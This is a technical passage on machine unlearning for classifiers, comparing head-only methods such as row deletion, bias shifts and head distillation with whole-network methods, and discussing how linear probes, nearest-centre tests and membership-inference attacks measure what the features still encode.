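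### Why not simply delete the row?

Liu and colleagues decide against deleting the forget class's weights from the last layer because doing so cannot remove individual examples, lowers accuracy on the retained data, and changes only one model in the family.

The second reason does not hold if deletion means removing the class from the list of possible answers. The other classes' scores stay the same, so images from those classes that were classified correctly still are, and retain accuracy cannot fall and may rise. By the paper's own measures, deleting one row from each ResNet-18 model would have done better than FIUn, with 0% forget accuracy and retain accuracy still at about 100%. As for the third reason, the operator can delete the row from every inherited model as easily as from one.

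Setting a class's row to zero, unlike deleting it, leaves the class with a score equal to its constant, and the class still wins whenever every other score is lower. A class can also still win after its row is shrunk. In the three-class example from the first section, the image of C scored 2.0 for C, −0.9 for A and −1.1 for B. Cutting row C to a tenth would reduce C's score to 0.2, which would still be the highest. FIUn reached 0% because, for every forget image, some other class scored higher than the forget class's remaining score.

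Deletion does leave a mark, which Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer (2020), in *Machine Unlearning*, studied in one of the earliest papers on forgetting classes. They had in mind systems such as face recognition, in which one person may own all the data for a class. Suppose a classifier gives these average scores:

| | Score for C | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images of C | 6 | −1 | −3 |
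| Images of A | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Images of B | 0 | 1 | 5 |

After the operator deletes row C, the remaining scores average 3 on images of A and B but −2 on images of C, because training pushed the scores for A and B down on images of C. Training without C would not have done this. Anyone who sees the raw scores can therefore identify images of the deleted class by their low scores.

Their remedy, linear filtration, passes the scores through a matrix chosen to correct the averages. Let the columns of $M$ be the average score vectors of the classes. Let $B$ be the same matrix without the forget class's scores, and with the forget class's column replaced by a target $z$. The filter is

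$$F=BM^{-1},$$

which leaves the average scores of the retain classes as they were and sends the forget class's average to $z$. Setting $z=(-1,-3)$ in the example gives plain deletion. The version they recommend, normalisation, shifts both entries up by the same amount until their average matches that of the other classes. Here the shift is 5, so $z=(4,2)$. With the scores in the order C, A, B, the filter works out as

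$$F=\begin{pmatrix}5/6&1&0\\5/6&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The filter $F$ adds five-sixths of the old score for C to each of the scores for A and B, and then drops C. Leaving out the constants, the old scores are $W\phi(x)$, and $F(W\phi(x))=(FW)\phi(x)$, so the operator can store $FW$ as the new head and delete $W$ instead of running the filter after the old head. In the new head, the rows for A and B each contain five-sixths of the old row for C.

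Normalisation adds the same number to every remaining score of an image. This doesn't change the softmax output, so the predicted labels and probabilities are exactly those that plain deletion gives. In a comparison over 100 CIFAR-10 models, Baumhauer and colleagues found that the probabilities for aeroplane images after normalisation matched those of models retrained without aeroplanes well. Plain deletion would have matched them equally well. Normalisation has an advantage only against someone who sees the raw scores, a case they test by training a second classifier to tell the raw scores of an unlearned model from those of a retrained one.

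Baumhauer and colleagues explicitly aimed for "weak unlearning", which requires only that the model's outputs follow the distribution they would have had after retraining. They chose this weaker aim because it is hard to understand how a network represents what it has learned.

### Heads that pass the usual tests

In *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024) built a head-only method, head distillation, to show that the usual tests are too easy to pass.

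1. Copy the original network and freeze the copy's extractor.
2. For each training image, take the original network's scores and set the forget class's score to minus infinity. The softmax then gives that class a probability of zero and divides the rest among the other classes in their old proportions.
3. Train the copy's head to reproduce these probabilities, on forget and retain images alike.

The training target is what the original network would output if the forget class's row were deleted from its head. A head can meet this target almost perfectly by leaving its other rows unchanged and giving the forget class an extremely low score, so training takes a few seconds to approach a result that deletion gives immediately.

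Jeon and colleagues compared head distillation with five established methods that can change the whole network. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, whose head is a single linear layer, head distillation took 6.2 seconds and was 30 to 60 times faster than the other five. Retraining took more than two and a half hours. All six methods brought forget accuracy to zero, and head distillation kept test accuracy at a comparable level.

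They also ran a membership-inference attack, which uses a model's outputs to guess whether an image was in its training data. The attack should ideally score the same on the unlearned model as on the retrained reference, and head distillation came closest of the six methods. The attack scored 10.6 on the reference, between 0 and 1.6 on four of the other methods, and 25.4 on the fifth. When they compared output probabilities directly with the reference's, head distillation came second. Head distillation leaves every feature unchanged, yet it beat most of the methods that change the extractor.

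An even simpler procedure does almost as well. Seo, Kim and Han (2024), in *Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment*, take the original network and fine-tune only its linear head on a small sample of retained images. The head sees no forget images at all. Averages over five runs were:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget accuracy, original (%) | 92.9 | 76.8 | 51.2 |
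| Forget accuracy, head fine-tuned (%) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Attack success, original | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Attack success, retrained | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Attack success, head fine-tuned | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

Seo and colleagues write that the fine-tuned model outperforms the retrained one on the attack. If lower scores are better, this is true on the two CIFAR datasets but not on Tiny-ImageNet, where the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher. But lower scores aren't better if the aim is to match the retrained model. On CIFAR-10, the attack classified none of the deleted images as training data for the fine-tuned model, compared with 37% for the retrained model, and a gap that large would help someone tell the two models apart. The paper's wider point still stands, because anyone who treats a low score as success would approve a model whose extractor is unchanged.

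Membership inference attacks usually rely on a model being more confident about images it trained on. When a class's row has been removed from the last layer, the model often has low confidence on that class's images regardless of what its extractor learned from them, so its confidence reveals little about whether it trained on them. Gao and colleagues leave these attacks out of their study of class unlearning because they want to know whether someone can retrieve the class, which membership inference does not test.

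### Changing the head or changing everything

Gao and colleagues ran seven unlearning methods twice, once on the whole network and once on the head alone, to find out how much the methods gain by changing the extractor. The extractors had been trained on the forget images. The table below gives results for removing one class from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over all ten choices of class. Each cell gives retain accuracy, then forget accuracy, in per cent. The original network scored 94.0 on both.

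| Method | How it works | Whole network | Head only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains on retained data | 94.3 / 47.7 | 93.2 / 0.0 |
| NegGrad+ | Raises the loss on forget data, lowers it on retained data | 92.9 / 0.0 | 93.1 / 0.0 |
| Random label | Gives forget images random other labels | 92.9 / 0.0 | 93.4 / 0.0 |
| SalUn | Does the same, changing only the most relevant weights | 93.2 / 0.0 | 93.4 / 0.0 |
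| SVD | Removes forget-class directions without training | 92.0 / 0.0 | 93.5 / 0.0 |
| SCRUB | Moves away from the original's outputs on forget data only | 91.4 / 0.0 | 93.1 / 0.0 |
| UNSIR | Damages the class with noise, then repairs the rest | 91.8 / 0.5 | 94.5 / 0.0 |

Six of the seven methods kept more accuracy on the retained classes when they changed only the head than when they changed the whole network. The exception was fine-tuning, which lost one point when limited to the head but removed the target class completely, whereas fine-tuning the whole network only half removed it.

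Fine-tuning a head on retained images removes a class those images don't contain because a ResNet's features, which are averages of ReLU outputs, are never negative. Each training step on a retained image subtracts some of its features from the head's row for the forget class and adds some to the row for the image's own class. The dot product of any two images' features is zero or more, so the step also tends to lower the forget class's score on images of the forget class and raise the retained class's score on them. When the whole network trains, changes to the extractor can also reduce the loss, so the forget row probably changes less.

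Head-only unlearning did not always succeed. On three CIFAR-10 classes, SVD left forget accuracy at 68.5% when it changed only the head and 57.4% when it changed the whole network, so it failed both ways. On a single CIFAR-100 class, SCRUB left forget accuracy at 5.0% in the head-only version, compared with 0.2% for the whole network. Head-only NegGrad+ completely removed ten CIFAR-100 classes, but retain accuracy fell to 66.9%, four points below the whole-network version. These failures come from how each method searches for new weights. Deleting the forgotten classes' rows from the head would have brought forget accuracy to zero in every case without lowering retain accuracy.

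### Why one row is enough

Gao and colleagues explain the success of head-only unlearning by neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. It appears when training continues until the network makes almost no errors on its training data, and it has four parts:

- All training images of a class have nearly the same features, so they sit close to the class's mean.
- Measured from their common centre, the class means have equal lengths and are as far apart in direction as possible.
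- Each class's row in the head points in the same direction as its mean.
- The head's answer is always the class with the nearest mean.

With $K$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means is $-1/(K-1)$. With three classes, the means are 120 degrees apart. With ten, the cosine is $-1/9$, so the means are close to perpendicular.

Their Proposition 1 works out what happens to such a head under NegGrad, which raises the loss on the forget class while lowering it on the others. Write $\mu_i$ for the mean of class $i$, measured from the common centre, and $p_c(\mu_i)$ for the probability that the head gives class $c$ at that point. Assume that the features stay fixed at these means and that a penalty of strength $\lambda$ stops the weights from growing without limit. Setting the derivative for the forget row $w_k$ to zero gives

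$$\lambda w_k=-\bigl(1-p_k(\mu_k)\bigr)\mu_k-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i\ne k}p_k(\mu_i)\,\mu_i .$$

The retain classes are all in the same position relative to $k$, so $p_k(\mu_i)$ has one value for all of them, say $q$. The means add up to zero, so the retain means add up to $-\mu_k$. Substituting both facts gives

$$\lambda w_k=-\Bigl(1-p_k(\mu_k)-\frac{q}{K-1}\Bigr)\mu_k .$$

The bracket is positive because the head now gives class $k$ little probability anywhere, so the forget row points exactly opposite to its own class mean. The same calculation for a retain class $i$ gives a row proportional to $\alpha\mu_i+\beta\mu_k$, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ positive. Each retain row still points mostly along its own class mean but leans slightly towards the forget class's mean, similar to how linear filtration adds part of the old forget row to every other row.

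A corollary applies to a head that picks the class whose row makes the smallest angle with the features. At the forget mean, the forget row has a cosine of −1, the lowest possible, and every other row has a higher cosine. The model therefore never labels a training image of the forget class correctly, even though the features are unchanged.

The geometry also explains why the other classes are hardly affected. With ten classes whose means and rows have length 1, reversing the forget row makes an image at the forget mean score −1 for its own class and −0.11 for each of the others. An image at a retain mean still scores 1 for its own class, and its score for the forget class rises only from −0.11 to 0.11. With 100 classes, that score rises only from −0.01 to 0.01.

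In the trained networks, Gao and colleagues found the pattern the proposition predicts. After unlearning, the retain rows still pointed close to their class means, while the forget row had moved well away from its class mean. They call this "feature-classifier misalignment".

Reversing a row is a poor way to hide the forgotten class from someone who can read the weights. If the proposition's assumptions hold exactly, multiplying the row by −1 makes it point at the forget mean again, and the head recognises the class without anyone supplying an image of it. Deleting the row rules out this method of recovery.

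Neural collapse describes classes that a network was trained on end to end, so it is less relevant to last-layer transfer, where the frozen extractor was never trained to map the images of a new class to a single point. The proposition may therefore not describe the head. Deleting a row still reduces forget accuracy to zero in a last-layer model and still cannot lower retain accuracy, because the argument for those results does not depend on neural collapse.

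### Hiding a class with a single number

An even smaller change to the head can bring forget accuracy to zero. Lowering the forget class's bias, the constant added to its score, by more than the class's largest margin over the next-highest score on any image stops the model from ever predicting that class. In a 100-class ResNet-18, this changes one of the head's 51,300 parameters and none in the extractor.

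In the three-class example, the image of C has a score of 2.0 for C and −0.9 for A. Subtracting 3 from the bias of C lowers its score to −1.0, so the classifier predicts A. Forget accuracy for this image is then zero, but the softmax still gives C a probability of 0.33.

This way of hiding a class also reveals which class was hidden, because anyone who reads the weights can see that the biases are now 0, 0 and −3. Adding 3 to the last bias restores the original model.

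Someone who sees only the output probabilities can get almost as far. The difference between two classes' log probabilities equals the difference between their scores. Here it is −0.1 for C against A, so adding 3 recovers the original lead of 2.9. Subtracting a larger number lowers the probability of C but doesn't change how images rank by their resemblance to C relative to A. The operator can prevent this by releasing only the winning label or by deleting the row.

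### Classes and single examples

It is easy to bring forget accuracy to zero for a class because the class has its own row in the head, and the retrained reference never predicts it. A single photograph of a cat has no row of its own, and the reference would probably still classify it as a cat, just as the refitted head in Ahmed and colleagues' experiment still classified most of the deleted images correctly.

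The trace a single training image leaves in a network is usually a better fit to that image than to a similar one outside the training set. In Jeon and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10, the retrained network correctly labelled 100% of its training images and 95.6% of test images. To match retraining after a random deletion from such a network, a method would have to lower accuracy on the deleted images from about 100% to about 96%, while keeping it at 100% on the retained images of the same classes.

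Once neural collapse is complete, no new head can separate a deleted cat image from the retained ones. They all have the same features, so any head gives them the same scores, and one that classifies the retained cats correctly also classifies the deleted one correctly. The extractor fitted the deleted image by moving its features to the class mean, so the operator would have to change the extractor to undo that. Retraining several of the top layers lets the operator change more of the model, but the frozen layers below were still trained on the deleted image.

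Retraining only the top layers to remove whole classes does well on output tests. Jeon and colleagues test EU-5, which retrains the last five layers from scratch and freezes the rest. Removing one CIFAR-10 class took about a minute and a half. Forget accuracy was zero, and test accuracy was 95.3%, close to the fully retrained network's 95.6%. When EU-5 removed five ImageNet classes, forget accuracy was again zero, but test accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 75.9% after full retraining.

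Single examples are hard to remove because the extractor trained on them. If the extractor never trained on an image, refitting the head removes that image as exactly as it removes a class.

### Equal outputs, different features

Better tests of the outputs would not settle what the features hold. By Yong, Ong and Chan's theorem, matching outputs don't guarantee matching features, and a short calculation shows how the head can make up for a difference. For any invertible matrix $M$,

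$$W\phi(x)=\bigl(WM^{-1}\bigr)\bigl(M\phi(x)\bigr),$$

so a model with features $M\phi(x)$ and head $WM^{-1}$ gives the same scores as the original on every possible image. In this case the difference doesn't affect which classes a linear classifier can separate, because any new head for one model can be converted into a head for the other.

Features can also differ in directions that don't affect the head's scores. A ten-class head on a ResNet-18 has ten rows and takes 512 features as input, so there are at least 502 such independent directions. Suppose the retrained reference computes features $(a,b,0)$ for every image, while an unlearned model computes $(a,b,1)$ for images of the forget class and $(a,b,0)$ for all others. Both models use the same head, which gives the third feature a weight of zero. They return identical scores for every image, so no test of their outputs could tell them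 apart. But a new linear classifier trained on the unlearned model's features could identify the forget class perfectly from the third feature alone.

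## Probes on frozen features, compared with networks that never saw the class

A linear probe can detect such a difference. The tester discards the model's head and trains a new linear classifier on the frozen features, using correct labels for every class, including the forget class. If this classifier recognises new images of the forget class, the features still separate that class from the others, whatever the original head outputs.

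Probes often recognise classes that a network never trained on, so a high score alone doesn't show that the deleted images left a trace. The tester has to run the same probe on the retrained reference and compare the scores. In last-layer transfer, the reference has the same extractor as the model under test, so the two scores are always equal.

### How a linear probe works

1. Freeze the extractor $\phi$, including its normalisation averages, and compute the features of labelled images from every class.
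2. Fit a new head to these features, with a row of weights and a constant for each class.
3. Count how many fresh images of the forget class the new head labels correctly. Call this share $R(\phi)$.
4. Repeat with the retrained reference's extractor, using the same images and settings.

The residue is whatever in the features lets a classifier recognise the forget class. The excess residue is the part that goes beyond what the retrained reference shows, and a probe measures it as

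$$E=R(\phi_{\text{unlearned}})-R(\phi_{\text{reference}}).$$

Lee and colleagues use a linear probe of this kind in *ESC* to test for knowledge deletion. They call the test Knowledge Retention, and Cai and colleagues adopt it.

None of these steps uses the old head, so a probe must give the same result before and after head-only unlearning, whether the operator refitted the head, deleted or reversed a row, or lowered a bias. If fitting the probe involves randomness, its score varies from run to run, but the distribution of scores is the same before and after.

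In last-layer transfer, fitting a probe repeats the fine-tuning that produced the model. A tester who uses the original images and settings therefore rebuilds the original head, and $R(\phi)$ equals the model's forget accuracy before any attempt at unlearning.

### The nearest-class-centre test

A simpler test, which requires no fitting, averages the features of each class's labelled images to get a centre $\mu_k$ and gives a new image the label of the closest centre. Gao and colleagues report this test beside the linear probe because it measures whether the images of a class still cluster around their own mean, which is slightly different from what the probe measures.

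The test is itself a linear classifier. The squared distance from features $f$ to a centre is

$$\|f-\mu_k\|^2=\|f\|^2-2\mu_k\cdot f+\|\mu_k\|^2 ,$$

and $\|f\|^2$ is the same for every class, so the closest centre is the one with the highest value of $\mu_k\cdot f-\tfrac12\|\mu_k\|^2$. Each class's row is its centre, and its constant depends only on the centre's length. In the three-class example from the first section, the image at (−0.9, −1.1) scores −1.4 for A, −1.6 for B and 1.0 for C.

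A fitted probe can also separate classes along directions other than the line between their centres. Suppose class P has images at (0, 0) and (4, 4), and class Q has images at (1, 0) and (5, 4). The centres are (2, 2) and (3, 2). The image at (4, 4) is closer to Q's centre and the image at (1, 0) is closer to P's, so the nearest-centre test gets half the images wrong. Subtracting the second feature from the first gives 0 for every P and 1 for every Q, and a linear probe can learn that rule. If a class scores high on the probe and low on the nearest-centre test, the features still distinguish it from other classes, but its images are poorly clustered.

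### Choices that change the score

The number of labelled images matters most when it is small compared with the number of features. A ResNet-18 gives 512 features, and a linear classifier with 512 weights and a constant can fit any labels to 513 images, unless their features line up in a special way. Accuracy on the images used for fitting is then uninformative, so the tester needs new ones. Even with plenty of data, an extractor that trained on the deleted images usually places them more neatly than new images of the same class, so accuracy can differ between the two groups.

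A more flexible probe may detect information that a linear one misses. Cai and colleagues also trained a small neural network on the features. On retrained models, averaged over 21 settings, the linear probe recognised 78.4% of forget-class test images and the small network 80.9%. After a feature edit called LEACE, which makes the average features of all classes equal, the linear probe fell to 22.8% while the small network still reached 71.0%. The choice of probe therefore matters much more for features altered to defeat linear classifiers than for ordinary ones.

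Forget accuracy also depends on how readily the probe assigns the forget label. A probe that assigns it too often will score well on the forget class and badly on neighbouring classes. Retain accuracy under the same probe shows part of this drop. A detector that only separates forget images from retained ones, scored by AUC, avoids the problem. Its AUC is the probability that a random forget image gets a higher score than a random retained image, so 50% is chance level.

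### Probe results for unlearned and retrained networks

Gao and colleagues trained probes on the full training set, including the forget classes, and scored them on test images. They used ResNet-18 for the two CIFAR datasets and ResNet-50 for Tiny-ImageNet. The original networks had been trained on every class, and the unlearning methods could change all their layers. The table gives the probe's accuracy on the forget classes, in per cent, averaged over five or ten choices of forget classes.

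| | CIFAR-10, 1 class | CIFAR-10, 3 classes | CIFAR-100, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 10 classes | Tiny-ImageNet, 1 class | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 60.8 | 66.1 |
| Retrained reference | 77.4 | 67.3 | 85.2 | 60.9 | 46.4 | 30.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 89.7 | 90.4 | 73.8 | 74.5 | 56.0 | 63.8 |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1 | 73.9 | 67.2 | 62.3 | 58.0 | 54.7 |
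| Random label | 92.5 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 72.1 | 58.0 | 57.8 |
| SalUn | 92.6 | 89.6 | 77.8 | 72.7 | 55.6 | 56.5 |
| SVD | 61.8 | 83.6 | 67.0 | 74.1 | 60.4 | 63.6 |
| SCRUB | 74.8 | 78.2 | 72.4 | 66.9 | 56.0 | 56.9 |
| UNSIR | 85.3 | 70.6 | 73.6 | 67.6 | 61.2 | 61.1 |

The gap between output accuracy and probe accuracy was largest for random labelling on CIFAR-10. The unlearned network never classified images of the forget class correctly, yet a probe on its features recognised 92.5% of the class's test images, almost as many as in the original network. When the forget class was aeroplanes, output accuracy fell to nearly zero within the first few training steps, while the probe's accuracy hardly changed throughout.

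Probes reach 77.4% even on networks that never trained on the class (second row), so 92.5% overstates how much forgotten knowledge is still in the network. The difference is about 15 points.

NegGrad+, SVD and SCRUB went below the reference in this setting, but their own accuracy on the retained classes was also lower, at 91.4% to 92.9% compared with 94.7% for the retrained networks. In four of the other five settings, every method left the forget classes easier to recognise than the reference did. The gap was largest for 20 classes of Tiny-ImageNet, at 24 to 33 points.

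The nearest-centre test separates the networks more sharply. On CIFAR-10 with one class forgotten, it correctly classified 94.0% of forget-class images in the original networks, 93.7% after SalUn and 80.3% after random labelling, but only 47.1% in networks retrained without the class. A network that never trained on a class tends not to cluster that class's images, though their class can still be read from its features.

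Yong and colleagues also ran linear probes on unlearned networks, and the results support their conclusion that output tests overestimate forgetting. Because they retrained ten networks rather than one, they can also check whether an unlearned network falls outside the range of retrained ones. The spreads that Gao and colleagues publish, such as 4.6 points for the retrained CIFAR-10 probe, mainly reflect differences between forget classes. They don't show how much the score for a fixed class would vary from one retraining to the next, so it is hard to say whether an excess of two or three points is meaningful.

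### When the retrained network scores higher than the original

On CIFAR-100 with one class forgotten, the retrained reference scored 85.2%, ten points above the original network, which had trained on hundreds of images of the class. All seven unlearning methods scored below the reference.

The retrained network's higher probe score on the forget class probably comes from the data used to fit the probe, since training without a class cannot plausibly teach a network more about it than training with it. The original network has fitted the class's training images, so their features sit in a tight cluster, while those of new images are more scattered. A probe fitted to the tight cluster gives the class too small a region. The retrained network's extractor was trained without those images, so their features scatter as widely as those of new images, and a probe fitted to them gives the class a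 larger region.

The probe's wider region for the forget class takes in space from neighbouring classes. On the retained classes, the retrained network's own head scored 76.0% and the probe on its features scored 74.1%. In the original network, they scored 74.6% and 74.5%. CIFAR-100 has 9,900 test images from the 99 retained classes, so a drop of 1.9 points is about 190 images. The forget class has only 100 test images, so if the probe moved most of those 190 images into it, most of the images the probe labelled as that class belonged to others.

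The choice of test can even change which network scores higher on the forgotten class. On Tiny-ImageNet with one class forgotten, the original network scored higher than the retrained one on the linear probe (60.8% against 46.4%) but lower on the nearest-centre test (60.0% against 71.2%). These averages cover five classes with 50 test images each, so some of the reversal may be noise. On the retained classes, the retrained network scored two points lower on the nearest-centre test than on the probe, as one would expect if the nearest-centre test assigned the forget label more often.

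Cai and colleagues report the harmonic mean of the probe's retain accuracy and its error rate on the forget class. A low score means the class is still easy to recognise. With one class forgotten, the score was 43.8 for the original CIFAR-100 network and 29.9 for the retrained one, the same order that Gao and colleagues found. The retrained network also scored lower on Tiny-ImageNet. On ModelNet40, a collection of three-dimensional shapes, the order reversed, and the original network scored 11.5 and the retrained one 34.9. Each figure averages only three choices of class, with spreads of up to 21 points.

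An AUC test doesn't depend on how large a region the probe gives a class. With 20 classes of CIFAR-100 forgotten, a detector trained to pick out their images did better on features from the original network, which had trained on those classes (96.4% AUC), than on features from the network retrained without them (89.8%).

The similarity of the remaining classes probably matters as well. CIFAR-100 sorts its classes into groups of five related ones. When Gao and colleagues removed a single class, such as bears, the other large carnivores stayed in the training set, and a network that has learned to tell lions, tigers and wolves apart has most of the features it needs to recognize a bear. The retrained reference fell to 60.9% when they removed ten classes, taking two whole groups at a time.

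### Why two studies of the same dataset disagree

Jeon and colleagues ran a similar test on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, but got a very different result for their control, a network retrained without the forget class. They replaced each network's head with a random one, froze the other layers, and trained the new head on a random 2% of the training set. The new head's accuracy on forget-class test images was at most 41% with the control's extractor. It was above 82% with extractors from three unlearning methods (random labelling, SalUn and Bad-T, which trains the network to imitate an untrained one on forget images).

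By this measure the excess is more than 40 points. Gao and colleagues found an excess of about 15 points for random labelling and SalUn on the same dataset and architecture. The results for the unlearned networks differ by only about ten points between the studies. Nearly all the disagreement comes from the reference, which is 77.4% in Gao and colleagues' study and 41% in the other.

Much of the difference probably comes from the amount of data. Two per cent of CIFAR-10 is 1,000 images, or about 100 per class, to train a head with 5,130 parameters. Gao and colleagues used 5,000 images per class. A hundred examples are plenty when a class forms a tight cluster, as the score of over 82% shows, but a scattered class needs many more. In Jeon and colleagues' plots of the features, the retrained network spread the forget class over several clusters, while SalUn and random labelling left it in one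 cluster.

The nearest-centre results support the same conclusion. On their retrained networks, Gao and colleagues got 77.4% with a fitted probe and 47.1% with class centres. Both classifiers used the same extractors, so the choice of classifier alone accounts for the 30-point difference, which is nearly the whole gap between the two studies.

Differences in training may explain some of the rest. Jeon and colleagues trained for 300 epochs (passes through the data) from a high learning rate, while Gao and colleagues started from a lower one and stopped early if progress stalled. Longer training could push a network closer to neural collapse, where an image of an unfamiliar class may land near the mean of a familiar one. However, Cai and colleagues found that absent classes became easier to recognise as retraining went on. The choice of class can't explain much, because results differed by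 less than five points across all ten CIFAR-10 classes.

Measuring probe accuracy at different numbers of labelled images, on a single set of extractors, would show how the excess depends on the number of labels. Until then, neither 15 nor 40 points can be treated as the true excess. The 15-point figure applies to someone with thousands of labelled images of the forgotten class, and the 40-point figure to someone with about a hundred.

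### Better networks recognise more of what they never saw

Cai and colleagues made the most extensive measurements of networks retrained without the forgotten classes, probing them in 66 combinations of dataset, architecture and number of classes forgotten. The probes recognised the absent classes more often where the original network was more accurate.

A correlation across datasets is weak evidence on its own, because an easy dataset gives high scores for every class, including the absent ones. But within the retraining runs, recovery of the absent classes also rose as the network became more accurate on the classes it was learning. The dataset and architecture stay fixed in those runs, so training on some classes does improve the features for others.

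On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, a linear probe recognised 4.6% of forget-class images from the features of a network with random weights, and 75.5% from those of the retrained network, which was trained without that class. Guessing among 100 classes would give 1%. Nearly all of the 75.5% therefore comes from training on other classes rather than from the architecture or the probe's own ability to find patterns.

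The effect also appears outside whole-image classification. In segmentation, a network labels every pixel, and the score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions. When five classes in the PASCAL VOC photographs were forgotten, a probe reached 67.6% overlap on them with the original network's features and 42.3% with the retrained network's. For drawing boxes around objects in the same photographs, the scores were 63.4% and 40.1%. The retrained networks' scores are far from zero in both tasks, but the gaps of 23 to 25 points are larger than in most of the classification results.

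Fine-tuning on the retained classes is therefore an unreliable way to make a class unrecognisable. If the extractor never trained on the class, more training on its neighbours may sharpen the features that identify it. If it did, the old clusters fade slowly. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, three epochs of fine-tuning on retained data lowered the probe's accuracy from 94.0% to 89.7%, still well above the reference.

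### From pretrained extractors to frozen ones

Gao and colleagues repeated their tests with vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuning every layer rather than only the last. The retrained reference model started from the same ImageNet weights and never saw the forget class during fine-tuning.

| Forget classes | Original | Retrained reference | Random label | NegGrad+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
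| CIFAR-10, 3 classes | 98.2 | 97.4 | 98.3 | 95.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 classes | 90.1 | 87.8 | 88.3 | 83.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1 class | 81.2 | 77.6 | 82.8 | 75.2 |

In the networks trained from scratch, leaving out three CIFAR-10 classes lowered the probe's score from 94.0% to 67.3%. In the models whose last layer alone was fine-tuned, it changed the score by less than one point. Most of the information that identifies the classes came from ImageNet, which also includes aeroplanes, ships, dogs and cats, and the retrained reference keeps all of that information. With one CIFAR-10 class forgotten, the reference still reached 97.7%.

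Cai and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which the extractor is frozen. They used ArcFace, a face-recognition network, as the extractor and fitted a linear head to tell apart 100 people from the VGGFace2 collection. For each deletion request, they fitted a new head on the same extractor, without images of the people to be forgotten, and used this as the retrained model.

With one person forgotten, the linear probe recognised 98.9% of test photographs of that person in both the original model and the retrained one. The spread across the three people tested shows that the probe recognised two of them in every photograph and the third in about 97%. With 20 people forgotten, the combined score of 2.0 implies that it still recognised about 99% of their photographs in both models. Unlearning methods that alter weights could change only the head in this setting, so their probe scores matched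 the original's.

Four of the seven models in the main comparison have frozen extractors: ArcFace, CLIP on CIFAR-100, CLIP on Tiny-ImageNet, and DINOv2 on photographs of people in the street. Averaged over all seven models, the linear probe scored 80.1% on originals and 78.4% on retrained models. The frozen models contribute nothing to this difference, so the difference must average about four points in the three networks trained from scratch.

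The scores in the ArcFace experiment are equal because of the method, so the useful result is how high they are. Outsiders with labelled photographs can recognise a deleted person almost every time.

### New heads on language models

In *DecisionUnlearn-Bench*, Wu and Lim (2026) run a related test on language models that sort bank customers' messages into 77 kinds of request. They compare models made to unlearn every training message of four kinds with models retrained without those messages. Training changes the extractors too, so they can differ between the unlearned and retrained models.

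For the probe-like test, they froze each extractor and trained a new head using only the retained kinds of request. The head never saw a labelled example of a forgotten kind, but it could still choose one because these models read the name and description of each option. A description such as "card arrival" carries meaning from pretraining. On average, the new heads recognised more messages of the forgotten kinds on unlearned extractors than on retrained ones. Wu and Lim acknowledge that the differences are uncertain, with three random starts per extractor and only four forgotten classes. The differences also don't show that anyone could extract the deleted messages.

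Their results for the retrained models are firmer and show an exception to the rule that a model retrained without a class never outputs it. The smallest model tested, retrained without the four kinds, still labelled 21% to 32% of the deleted messages correctly. When the researchers replaced the option names with meaningless codes and retrained, this fell to zero. On CLINC150, another collection of requests, models retrained without eight kinds labelled 51% to 78% of the deleted messages correctly with meaningful names, and at most one message in 791 with codes.

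Accuracy also depended on which classes the model could choose from. In one case, with the same weights, the retrained model got 27% right when choosing among all 77 classes, 46% when choosing among the four forgotten classes and eight similar ones, and 80% when the eight others were random. Image probes are affected in the same way, since a class is easier to recognise when none of the alternatives resemble it, and scores from a dataset with 10 classes can't be compared directly with scores from one with 200.

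### Excess residue when only the head was fine-tuned

Since a last-layer model and its reference share an extractor, the same $\phi$ goes in both places:

$$E=R(\phi)-R(\phi)=0 .$$

This holds for any probe, any amount of labelled data and any class, whether $R(\phi)$ is 98.9% or 20%. The extractor would have produced all of the residue even if the operator had never collected the forget data.

| What the extractor trained on | The reference's extractor | Excess residue after head-only unlearning |
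|---|---|---|
| No images of the class | The same | Zero |
| Other images of the class | The same | Zero |
| The deleted images | A new one, trained without them | Depends on the network |

Head-only unlearning leaves the probe score the same as the original network's. In the first table of probe results, the difference between this score and that of the reference network, which never saw the class, is about 17 and 27 points on CIFAR-10 (for one and three classes), −10 and 15 on CIFAR-100, and 14 and 36 on Tiny-ImageNet.

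The extractor with an excess of −10 was trained on every deleted image, so their influence is certainly present. An excess of zero from a probe is therefore weak evidence that an extractor is clean. For a last-layer model, there is stronger evidence, because the extractor is identical with and without the forget data. An auditor can check this without any labelled images by comparing the extractor's weights and normalisation averages with the published ones.

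The zero excess is relative to a reference that keeps the pretrained extractor. If the deleted photographs were in the pretraining data, comparison with a rerun of the transfer gives zero excess, but comparison with a reference also pretrained without them might not. A probe also doesn't use the head, so it gives the same result for an exactly refitted head and one with a single row deleted.

### Should an unlearned model match the reference or go below it?

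Researchers disagree about which probe score counts as success. Jeon et al., Yong et al., and Wu and Lim measure unlearning against models retrained without the forget class. On this view, if a probe can recognise the class from a retrained model's features, that ability doesn't come from the deleted data, so unlearning doesn't need to remove it. Jeon et al. use the term "over-unlearning" for a network that holds less information about the forget class than the retrained model does.

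Probe accuracy below the reference can also reveal the deletion. If a probe can recognise most wolves from the features of every network retrained without wolves, but not from those of the unlearned network, anyone who compares the networks can guess which class someone asked to remove.

Gao and colleagues disagree with using a network that never saw the forget class as the gold standard, because such a network already contains transferable features of that class. They look for methods that score below it when probed for the class, with some loss of accuracy on the retained classes. Cai and colleagues argue that a service that releases features should be judged by what recipients can recognise when they train new classifiers on those features.

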